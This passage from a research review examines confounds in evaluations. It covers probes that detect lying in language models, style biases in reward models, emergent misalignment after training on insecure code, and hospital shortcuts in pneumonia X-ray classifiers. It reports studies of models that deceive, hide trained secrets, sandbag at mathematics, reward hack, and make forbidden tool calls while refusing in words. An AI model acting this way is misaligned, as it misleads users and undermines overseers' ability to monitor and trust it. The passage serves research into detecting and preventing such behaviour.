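The models did not always manage to lie. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled as lies contained the right answer. (The check is rough: it counted one answer that mentioned World War II as a successful lie, because it was looking for "WWII".) Kumar scored the two groups separately:

| Model | Successful lies | Failed lies |
|---|---|---|
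| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A detector of false statements should have had trouble with the failed lies. This probe seems to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it does so. Kumar says the probe may be detecting an intention to deceive, which would be useful to a monitor, but thinks it more likely that the probe simply recognises the kind of prompt. A text-only baseline scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so the words of the answers revealed little, and the prompt is a more plausible cue than the style.

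Training on more styles doesn't remove this ambiguity. Kumar's styled data include each style under both labels, as Devbunova's paired training did for format, but an order to lie still precedes every lie in both the training and the test data. The score of 0.983 is good evidence that the probe works on new styles, although it would be just as high if the probe detected only the order to lie.

The probes also did badly on other kinds of deception. In the 27B model, the probe trained on lies the model was told to tell scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on a dataset where the model's stated answer contradicts its estimated belief. The second score is so far below chance that it suggests the probe relied on a cue that goes with lying in its training data and with honesty in the other dataset. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the other dataset did not help on average.

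### True and false answers under one persona

Von Klinski and colleagues studied falsehoods that a model tells in character. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes/no questions, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. One of the researchers checked the retained questions and answers by hand.

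A model playing a flat-earther isn't obviously lying when it says the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for it.

In the original dataset, the persona prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows one and no true answer does. The researchers therefore made a second version that puts both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, as though the model had just written them. This also reverses two of the confounds, because after "You are a staunch flat-earther", the false answer is the more likely one and the one that fits the instruction.

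They also built three smaller datasets that each set truth against a single confound:

- Likelihood: the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, mostly answered wrongly, the next wrong answer is more probable than the right one in every example.
- Persona belief: the system prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
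- Compliance: the system prompt demands a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give the answer away.

In anti-correlated test sets like these, the confound always indicates the wrong label. A probe that follows only the confound scores close to 0, whereas it would score 0.5 on a crossed dataset, so the shortcut is easy to identify. A score near 1 is harder to interpret, because a probe that predicts the opposite of what the confound indicates also gets it.

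### What the earlier probes followed

The researchers rebuilt eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear, so they differ mainly in their training data:

- The probe based on work by Marks, Tegmark, Bürger and others learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. One version used plain text and the other placed the statements in a chat.
- Zou and colleagues, and later Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, put the same true scientific facts after orders to be honest or dishonest.
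- Another probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues learned from short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.
- Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ordered honest and false answers, then asked the model whether it had lied and read the activations at its reply.
- Cundy and Gleave used DolusChat, about 130,000 true and false responses in which each pair shares one prompt.
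- MacDiarmid and colleagues contrasted "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you a helpful AI?", and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did the same with "Are you being deceptive?"

These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe follows the truth:

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
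| Facts, in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Ordered honesty (Zou) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Ordered honesty (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
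| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe fails at least one test, and all but one score below 0.5 on compliance. The exception scores 0.96 on compliance, but its ranking is reversed on the original persona data (0.20) and on persona belief (0.00), so the high score doesn't show that it is reliable. The low compliance scores are consistent with the training data. In the ordered-honesty sets, the statements in both classes are true and differ only in whether they follow the instruction. Even when plain facts are presented in a chat, they respond to a request to state a fact, so a false statement also fails to follow the instruction.

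The "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers follow the same persona prompt. The probe scores 0.99 when both follow the ordinary assistant prompt, so inserting the answers doesn't cause the drop. One possible reason is that a model playing a flat-earther treats "the Earth is round" as the lie. If lying depends on what the active persona believes, the error may be in the label rather than the probe. The probe's score of 0.99 on the Nora dataset counts against this explanation, though that prompt describes Nora's view without pushing the model to express it.

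The three confound tests only roughly predict how well a probe performs on the personas. On Llama, the DolusChat probe almost completely fails the compliance test but does well under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain undiscovered.

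### Training on answers that disobey

They train their new probe on the same true and false facts, in affirmative and negated form, and add what they call forced-opposite questions. For example, a system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" as the answer in one copy and "No" in the other, and label each copy by whether its answer is correct. The wrong answer follows the instruction, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability it divides between the two answers. The training data therefore include cases where the true answer is neither the one the model was told to give nor the one it is likely to give.

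They built up to this probe in steps:

| Version | Same persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in plain text, read at the statement's last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same facts, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Facts placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Reading a different token produced the largest gain on the personas, similar to how the largest gain for Kumar's 27B probe came with a different layer. The forced-opposite questions then improved results further and removed the dependence on compliance.

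The perfect scores on the three confound tests are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from the same kinds of confound. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. Under the shared persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe scored slightly higher, at 0.934, and the new probe scored only 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard. All the conversations had a single turn, but models often drift into a persona over a long conversation.

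Varying the instruction independently of the truth answers the objection that a probe merely detects an order to lie. But researchers inserted or ordered the lies in this training set, all of them about textbook facts. A separate test is needed to show how a probe handles lies that a model tells on its own.

### Lies that nobody ordered

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used lie detectors to decide which of a model's responses need careful review during training. In DolusChat's scenarios, an AI system knows something damaging, such as a security breach, and a user asks a question to which that information is relevant. The researchers collected truthful and deceptive responses from two Llama models. They instructed the models to deceive to get most of the deceptive responses, but the models gave some without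 that instruction.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses in the test | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Unprompted | 271 | 122 |
| AUROC, all deceptive responses pooled | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Unprompted lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

Unprompted lies are so rare that failing to detect them has little effect on the pooled scores. When two groups of lies are compared with the same truthful responses, the pooled AUROC is the average of their AUROCs, weighted by group size. A detector that was perfect on prompted lies and at chance on unprompted ones would score 0.909 × 1 + 0.091 × 0.5 = 0.95 on the 8B data and 0.98 on the 70B data.

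Unprompted lies might occur in harder scenarios, so the researchers also compared each lie with the truthful response to the same scenario. The detector scored the prompted lie higher in 90% to 100% of pairs. It scored the unprompted lie higher in only 54% to 61% of pairs at 8B and 53% to 72% at 70B, depending on whether it was trained on the model's own responses or on ready-made ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken. The lies it misses are subtle, relying on omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response does. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether his donation shipments are safe. The truthful response and the one labeled deceptive both reveal that explosives had passed through undetected, and the detector scores them within 0.01 of each other.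 In this case, the label is at least as doubtful as the detector. A language model labeled which responses were deceptive, and in a separate check its labels matched human labels on 86% of DolusChat responses.

This reading is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The prompted lies tend to be blatant and the unprompted ones subtle, so either difference could explain the gap. Separating the two would require prompted lies that are subtle and unprompted lies that are blatant, both labeled by humans. If the detector missed subtle lies whether or not they were prompted, this reading would be right. The detector would instead depend on the instruction to lie if it missed both subtle and blatant lies when they were unprompted.

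A smaller study gives a more favourable result. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive and had a language model label the responses. Probes trained on unprompted deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on unprompted deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on unprompted deception.

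That best probe was trained on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it can only have learned to tell an order to deceive from an order to be honest. Yet it also separated deceptive from honest responses when the prompt contained no such order. The unprompted scenarios alone were weak predictors of deception, since a probe trained and tested at the end of those prompts scored only 0.604. This supports Kumar's more charitable reading, in which the probe detects something like an intention to deceive. But Luikham tested only one model, and 0.918 was the best result from several token positions. When used to classify the type of deception, the probes trained on instructed deception correctly identified 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of omissions.

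### Varied training data and hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for varied training data. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including games, pressure to lie and false reports about earlier actions. Most labels depend on whether the last reply contradicts something earlier in the transcript. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

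Much of FIBS also has a crossed design. After an honest or a false answer, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a false one, so neither the word alone nor the first answer alone predicts the label.

Researchers can test detectors on unprompted lies by training a model to keep a secret and deny it. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models. One, for example, assumes that the user is female and states this in its written reasoning, but when a user asks, it replies that it doesn't know. The detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained secrets, where 0.50 is chance.

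The FIBS probes did much better on eight models of this kind, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one new. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hide an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. In another test, two models each denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which a detector that reads only the text could not do.

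These results are strong evidence that probes can detect more than orders to lie, but weaker evidence that variety made the difference. The FIBS probes are new designs, some of which read many layers and tokens, and each of the eight models had its own. Errors in the threshold also lower balanced accuracy but not AUROC. The test included only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged, which may have left out harder cases. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.908.

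Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on samples of FIBS ranging from about 3,000 to 153,000 rows. Probes trained on more rows were steadily better at detecting when an AI agent pursued a hidden task. Every sample contained all 28 families, so the experiment measures the benefit of more data. Measuring the benefit of variety would require changing the number of families while keeping the number of rows constant.

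Lies that models are instructed to tell can still be useful for training, provided that the data break the link between the instruction to lie and the label. They can't show on their own that a probe tracks lying, because that requires test cases in which researchers know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. They relied on the models' written reasoning as evidence of belief, which favours detectors that are also given that reasoning. One such detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained secrets.

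Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe's low score for the model that underperforms at mathematics may be correct, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when a user asks about it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They also checked the explanation with a separate tool for interpreting activations. Without independent evidence, researchers could explain away any missed lie by saying the model believed what it said.

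## Reward models and safety training that see only one style of conversation

A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to pick the best of several drafts. RLHF trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, so a shortcut in the reward model also changes how the assistant writes.

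To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the rewards r into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

probability = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 88% if A's reward is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose get high probabilities.

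People often choose the longer answer, so length helps the reward model predict their choices. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the preference data lean only slightly towards longer answers, but RLHF greatly amplifies this bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes similar biases towards paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

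### Why pairs in the same style hide the bias

Suppose a reward model gives an answer q points for its content and adds c points if it has headings, lists and bold type. Write s = 1 for a formatted answer and s = 0 for a plain one. The difference between two rewards is then

r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + c·(s(A) − s(B))

If both answers have the same style, the last term is zero for any c. Now let a right answer earn 2 points for content and a wrong one 1, and let formatting add 3:

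| | Wrong answer plain | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer plain | 2 against 1 | 2 against 4 |
| Right answer formatted | 5 against 1 | 5 against 4 |

The reward model picks the wrong answer only when the right one is plain and the wrong one is formatted. It would score 100% on a test made of same-style pairs, even if half the pairs were plain and half formatted. The confound is the difference in style between the two answers, and that difference is zero in every pair of such a test.

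A test also hides the bias when the confound is correlated with the better answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that test designers often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style.

### RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues varied correctness and style independently across general chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote almost all the answers, so authorship rarely revealed which answer was correct. For chat, they had it insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong. For safety, the correct response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming.

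The original answers were long and used Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o removed the markup to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Three versions of each right answer and three of each wrong one give nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: concise | normal | hard | hard |
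| Right: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right: Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

A reward model that always preferred the longer or more formatted answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on the easy pairs, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, including these:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
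| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average but did worse than chance on the hard pairs. Nemotron and BTRM differ by less than 2 points on same-style pairs and by almost 22 on the hard ones, so they would have looked about equal on a test with only same-style pairs.

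*Patterning in Practice* (2026) treats a high easy score with a low hard score as the sign that a reward model uses length or Markdown. SOLAR shows the reverse pattern, which suggests a preference for plainer answers. That bias partly explains why its hard score is the highest in the table.

Some of the loss on hard pairs may reflect a reasonable preference rather than a mistake. In the chat part, concise right answers averaged 40 tokens and wrong answers with Markdown averaged 489, and a reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with one error to a single correct sentence. This argument is weaker for code. The lengths were closer there, at 503 tokens for concise right answers and 658 for formatted wrong ones, and a program that fails its tests is of little use however well it is presented. The Skywork model's accuracy on hard pairs was only 30.7% for code and 28.4% for mathematics.

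Liu and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in training. Across assistants trained with four different reward models, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and performance on later tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older, widely used test. With so few reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51).

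### Rewording the answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the examples in RewardBench in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. Most of these changes affect both answers alike, so the better answer should still score higher. Accuracy fell for all kinds of reward model, sometimes to below chance. The best of seven standard reward models no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

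RewardBench itself contained an aligned confound. Every right answer to a mathematics problem gave its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong answer gave it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The models had therefore learned something about mathematics, but less than their original scores suggested.

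Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and its paraphrase y′. If s is the score that human raters gave, the training minimises

(r(y) − s)² + α·(r(y) − r(y′))²

where α sets how heavily inconsistency counts. On difficult chat pairs, this raised accuracy after the 28 changes from 54.1% to 57.7%, but lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety pairs, both figures fell. Oddly, on the difficult chat pairs the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average loss from the other changes fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. The method seems to help, though perhaps not by teaching the reward model to ignore wording.

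Correcting for length can also make a reward model less accurate, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two such corrections weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. In the terms used earlier for aligned confounds, the link between length and quality is partly world-induced, so a reward model that completely ignores length loses information about quality.

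### Newer reward models and judges

Developers increasingly ask a general language model to judge answers instead of a specially trained reward model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five such judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the five strongly preferred Markdown, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The order of the answers, which earlier researchers had worried about more, made almost no difference.

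Markdown may simply be easier to read, so the study also included two people who judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four biased judges. With 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, a range that includes the rate of the least biased judge but not that of the most biased.

Some reward models also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how typical each answer was of a given model's writing and compared that typicality with the answer's reward. Typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, but for 4% to 16% with individual language models. A test would therefore have to vary model-specific style independently of quality, as well as length and Markdown.

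*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a more natural version of the hard condition from votes in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous assistants. It keeps only pairs in which the losing answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and has at least as much Markdown. This avoids the artificial summaries in RM-Bench, and users' votes define which answer is better. But the shorter answer wins in every pair, so, as in the anti-correlated tests of lie detectors, a high score could also come from the opposite bias, toward shorter answers.

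### When training links format to behaviour

An assistant can also learn from its training data that a format calls for a certain behaviour. Developers assemble these data from separate collections for coding, refusals, conversation and so on, each with its own typical format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn these accidental links between format and behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days by writing a Python program.

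Murray and colleagues searched for such failures deliberately, so their examples don't show how often ordinary users meet them. But when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many new answers, the average failure rate was still tens of per cent for most of the behaviours they studied.

Links of this kind matter more when one of the collections teaches bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then gave harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice or praise for Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It was more common when the prompt resembled the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt suggested a coding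 context.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether ordinary chat data would remove the problem. They mixed the insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each from at least three separately trained copies. Half of the test used no system prompt. In the other half, a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

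| Model | Insecure code in training data | No system prompt | Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In these training data, requests for code always came with bad behaviour and chat messages with good behaviour, so format was an aligned confound. The ordinary test covers only the chat format, so a version of GPT-4o whose training data were nine-tenths insecure code would have passed it.

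GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers to the Python template, so the template alone doesn't cause them. But the template also mentions code, so the cue could be the topic of programming as well as the layout. A second experiment shows that a topic can be enough to trigger misaligned answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

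### Safety training on chat alone

A developer who discovers such a problem would probably add safety training afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the ordinary test and fell to 0.41% with the Python template. The researchers stress that this is about ten times the rate without the template, but it is only about 10 answers in 2,400, and less than one-fiftieth of the rate after mixed training with 20% insecure code. In this experiment, most of the benefit of chat training carried over to the code-like format.

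A study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that much less carried over. Their models had learned to reward hack, or earn reward by cheating, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the task. The models then became misaligned more broadly, so the researchers gave them RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by taking actions. The agentic tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

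"Up to 70%" is the largest figure from several tests. On that test, if a model misbehaved in 30% of runs before safety training, it would still misbehave in 21% afterwards. The agentic tests also differ from the chat tests in much more than format, since they give the model tools and different opportunities to misbehave. The result is strong evidence that passing a chat test doesn't show a model is safe for agentic work, but it doesn't show which difference between the tests matters.

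Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report a similar split in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Models that had first learned a set of good principles were then trained in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Afterwards, they cheated on new coding tasks but still cheated less than the original model on single-turn text tasks.

Laboratory training sets like the mixture of chat and insecure code don't show how common the problem is in commercial models. The researchers chose the bad data, so they knew which format to test. A developer with a few bad examples hidden among millions wouldn't know this, and the effect might also be much weaker. Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment in the Python format when only 5% of the training data were insecure code, but they didn't study reinforcement learning, which is how models learn to reward hack in practice.

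Their other experiments suggest that misalignment rates depend heavily on the details of training. They trained models to give false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that described this as the expected behaviour. Developers use these "inoculation prompts" so that a model doesn't conclude from bad examples that it should behave badly in general. The trained models mostly behaved well without the prompt, but could misbehave when the researchers used it again in the test. For GPT-4.1, the misalignment rate with the prompt was 21.6% after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers came from a model that reasoned first and the data included that reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own answers and often reasons before giving them, so commercial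 training may produce lower rates than the Python experiment did.

A test in the right format may still miss misalignment if it has few questions. After the 10,000 chat examples, two of the eight questions produced most of the remaining misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

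### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Models without any deliberately bad training can also behave differently when they have tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools such as one for changing a student's grade. Fixed rules then determined whether a tool call was unsafe. The last column covers only the requests that the model had refused in chat:

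| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to give way to an unsafe action. Command R rarely used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe, so its low rate doesn't show that it chose its actions carefully. A system prompt that stressed safety reduced the rate for all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

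The requests with tools were also worded differently, because they named the tools to use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools. They would need two more versions of each request, one with the chat wording and tools available, and one with the tool wording but no tools.

They also looked for a cause in the models' activations. A direction associated with refusal was weaker in requests with tools for four of the five models, and a weak signal predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But when the researchers restored the signal to its chat level, only 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls disappeared, mostly because the model stopped calling tools rather than calling them safely.

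Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, partly address the wording problem. In half of their prompts, the user states a goal without naming any tool. They tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call but refused in its final message. All six sometimes did this, and it happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check whether an action was authorised. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports refusals alongside prohibited tool calls.

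Some of these runs are less alarming than they sound. They include runs in which a model opens confidential patient records, reads them, and then refuses to share them, which protects the patients from the user. But if the model was not allowed to open the records at all, it still broke the rules, and an evaluator who scored only the final message would have recorded a safe refusal.

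## What happened when models moved to new hospitals, topics and production traffic

Researchers can also test a finished model on data from a new setting, such as another hospital, another topic or another company's users. In medicine this is called external validation. Nobody chooses what changes between the old data and the new, so the test gives a realistic idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it moves. But several things change at once. A new hospital has different scanners, different patients and different doctors writing the reports. If accuracy falls, researchers need a further experiment to tell whether the confound they blame caused the loss or merely accompanied it.

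### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labels there also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

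These are the AUROCs on images that the networks had not seen in training:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital separately, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its combined score but slightly above both separate scores.

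The pooled score is higher because AUROC compares a random pneumonia image with a random image without pneumonia, and in the pooled test these often come from different hospitals. Across the two hospitals, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, should have an AUROC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86, counting ties as half. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and measured 0.861.

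A network can easily learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of each image to show left and right, and these markers differ between hospitals, but most other regions of an image also revealed the hospital. Even within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

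Being able to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on it. Zech and colleagues therefore built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the way the cases were divided between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
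|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the internal test. With equal pneumonia rates, the gap between the internal test and Indiana almost disappeared. This is good evidence that hospital identity caused the inflated internal scores. The evidence that it also made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% interval around the lowest Indiana score, 0.641, runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the interval for the dataset with equal rates, which starts at 0.645.

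The network did slightly better in Indiana than it had within either of the hospitals whose data it was trained on, so the original fall from 0.931 to 0.815 was mostly due to 0.931 being too high.

Differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals can't explain why networks trained at a single hospital did worse elsewhere, because the hospital never varied in their training data. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH, but the NIH's own network reached only 0.750 there, so much of the drop may come from the NIH images being harder to classify. The NIH network scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, but this drop understates the problem, because it scored 0.107 lower than the network trained at Mount Sinai. Differences in patients, scanners and labelling rules could all have contributed, and no experiment in the study separates their effects.

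External validation also can't reveal a shortcut that works at both the original hospital and the new one. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled "collapsed lung" also show the tube. A network that detects tubes might do well at every hospital in the study, then miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet.

These networks are small by current standards, with about 7 million parameters and input images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. A larger network trained on the same data could also learn the shortcut, because it came from pooling hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

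### Subject matter mistaken for an author's style

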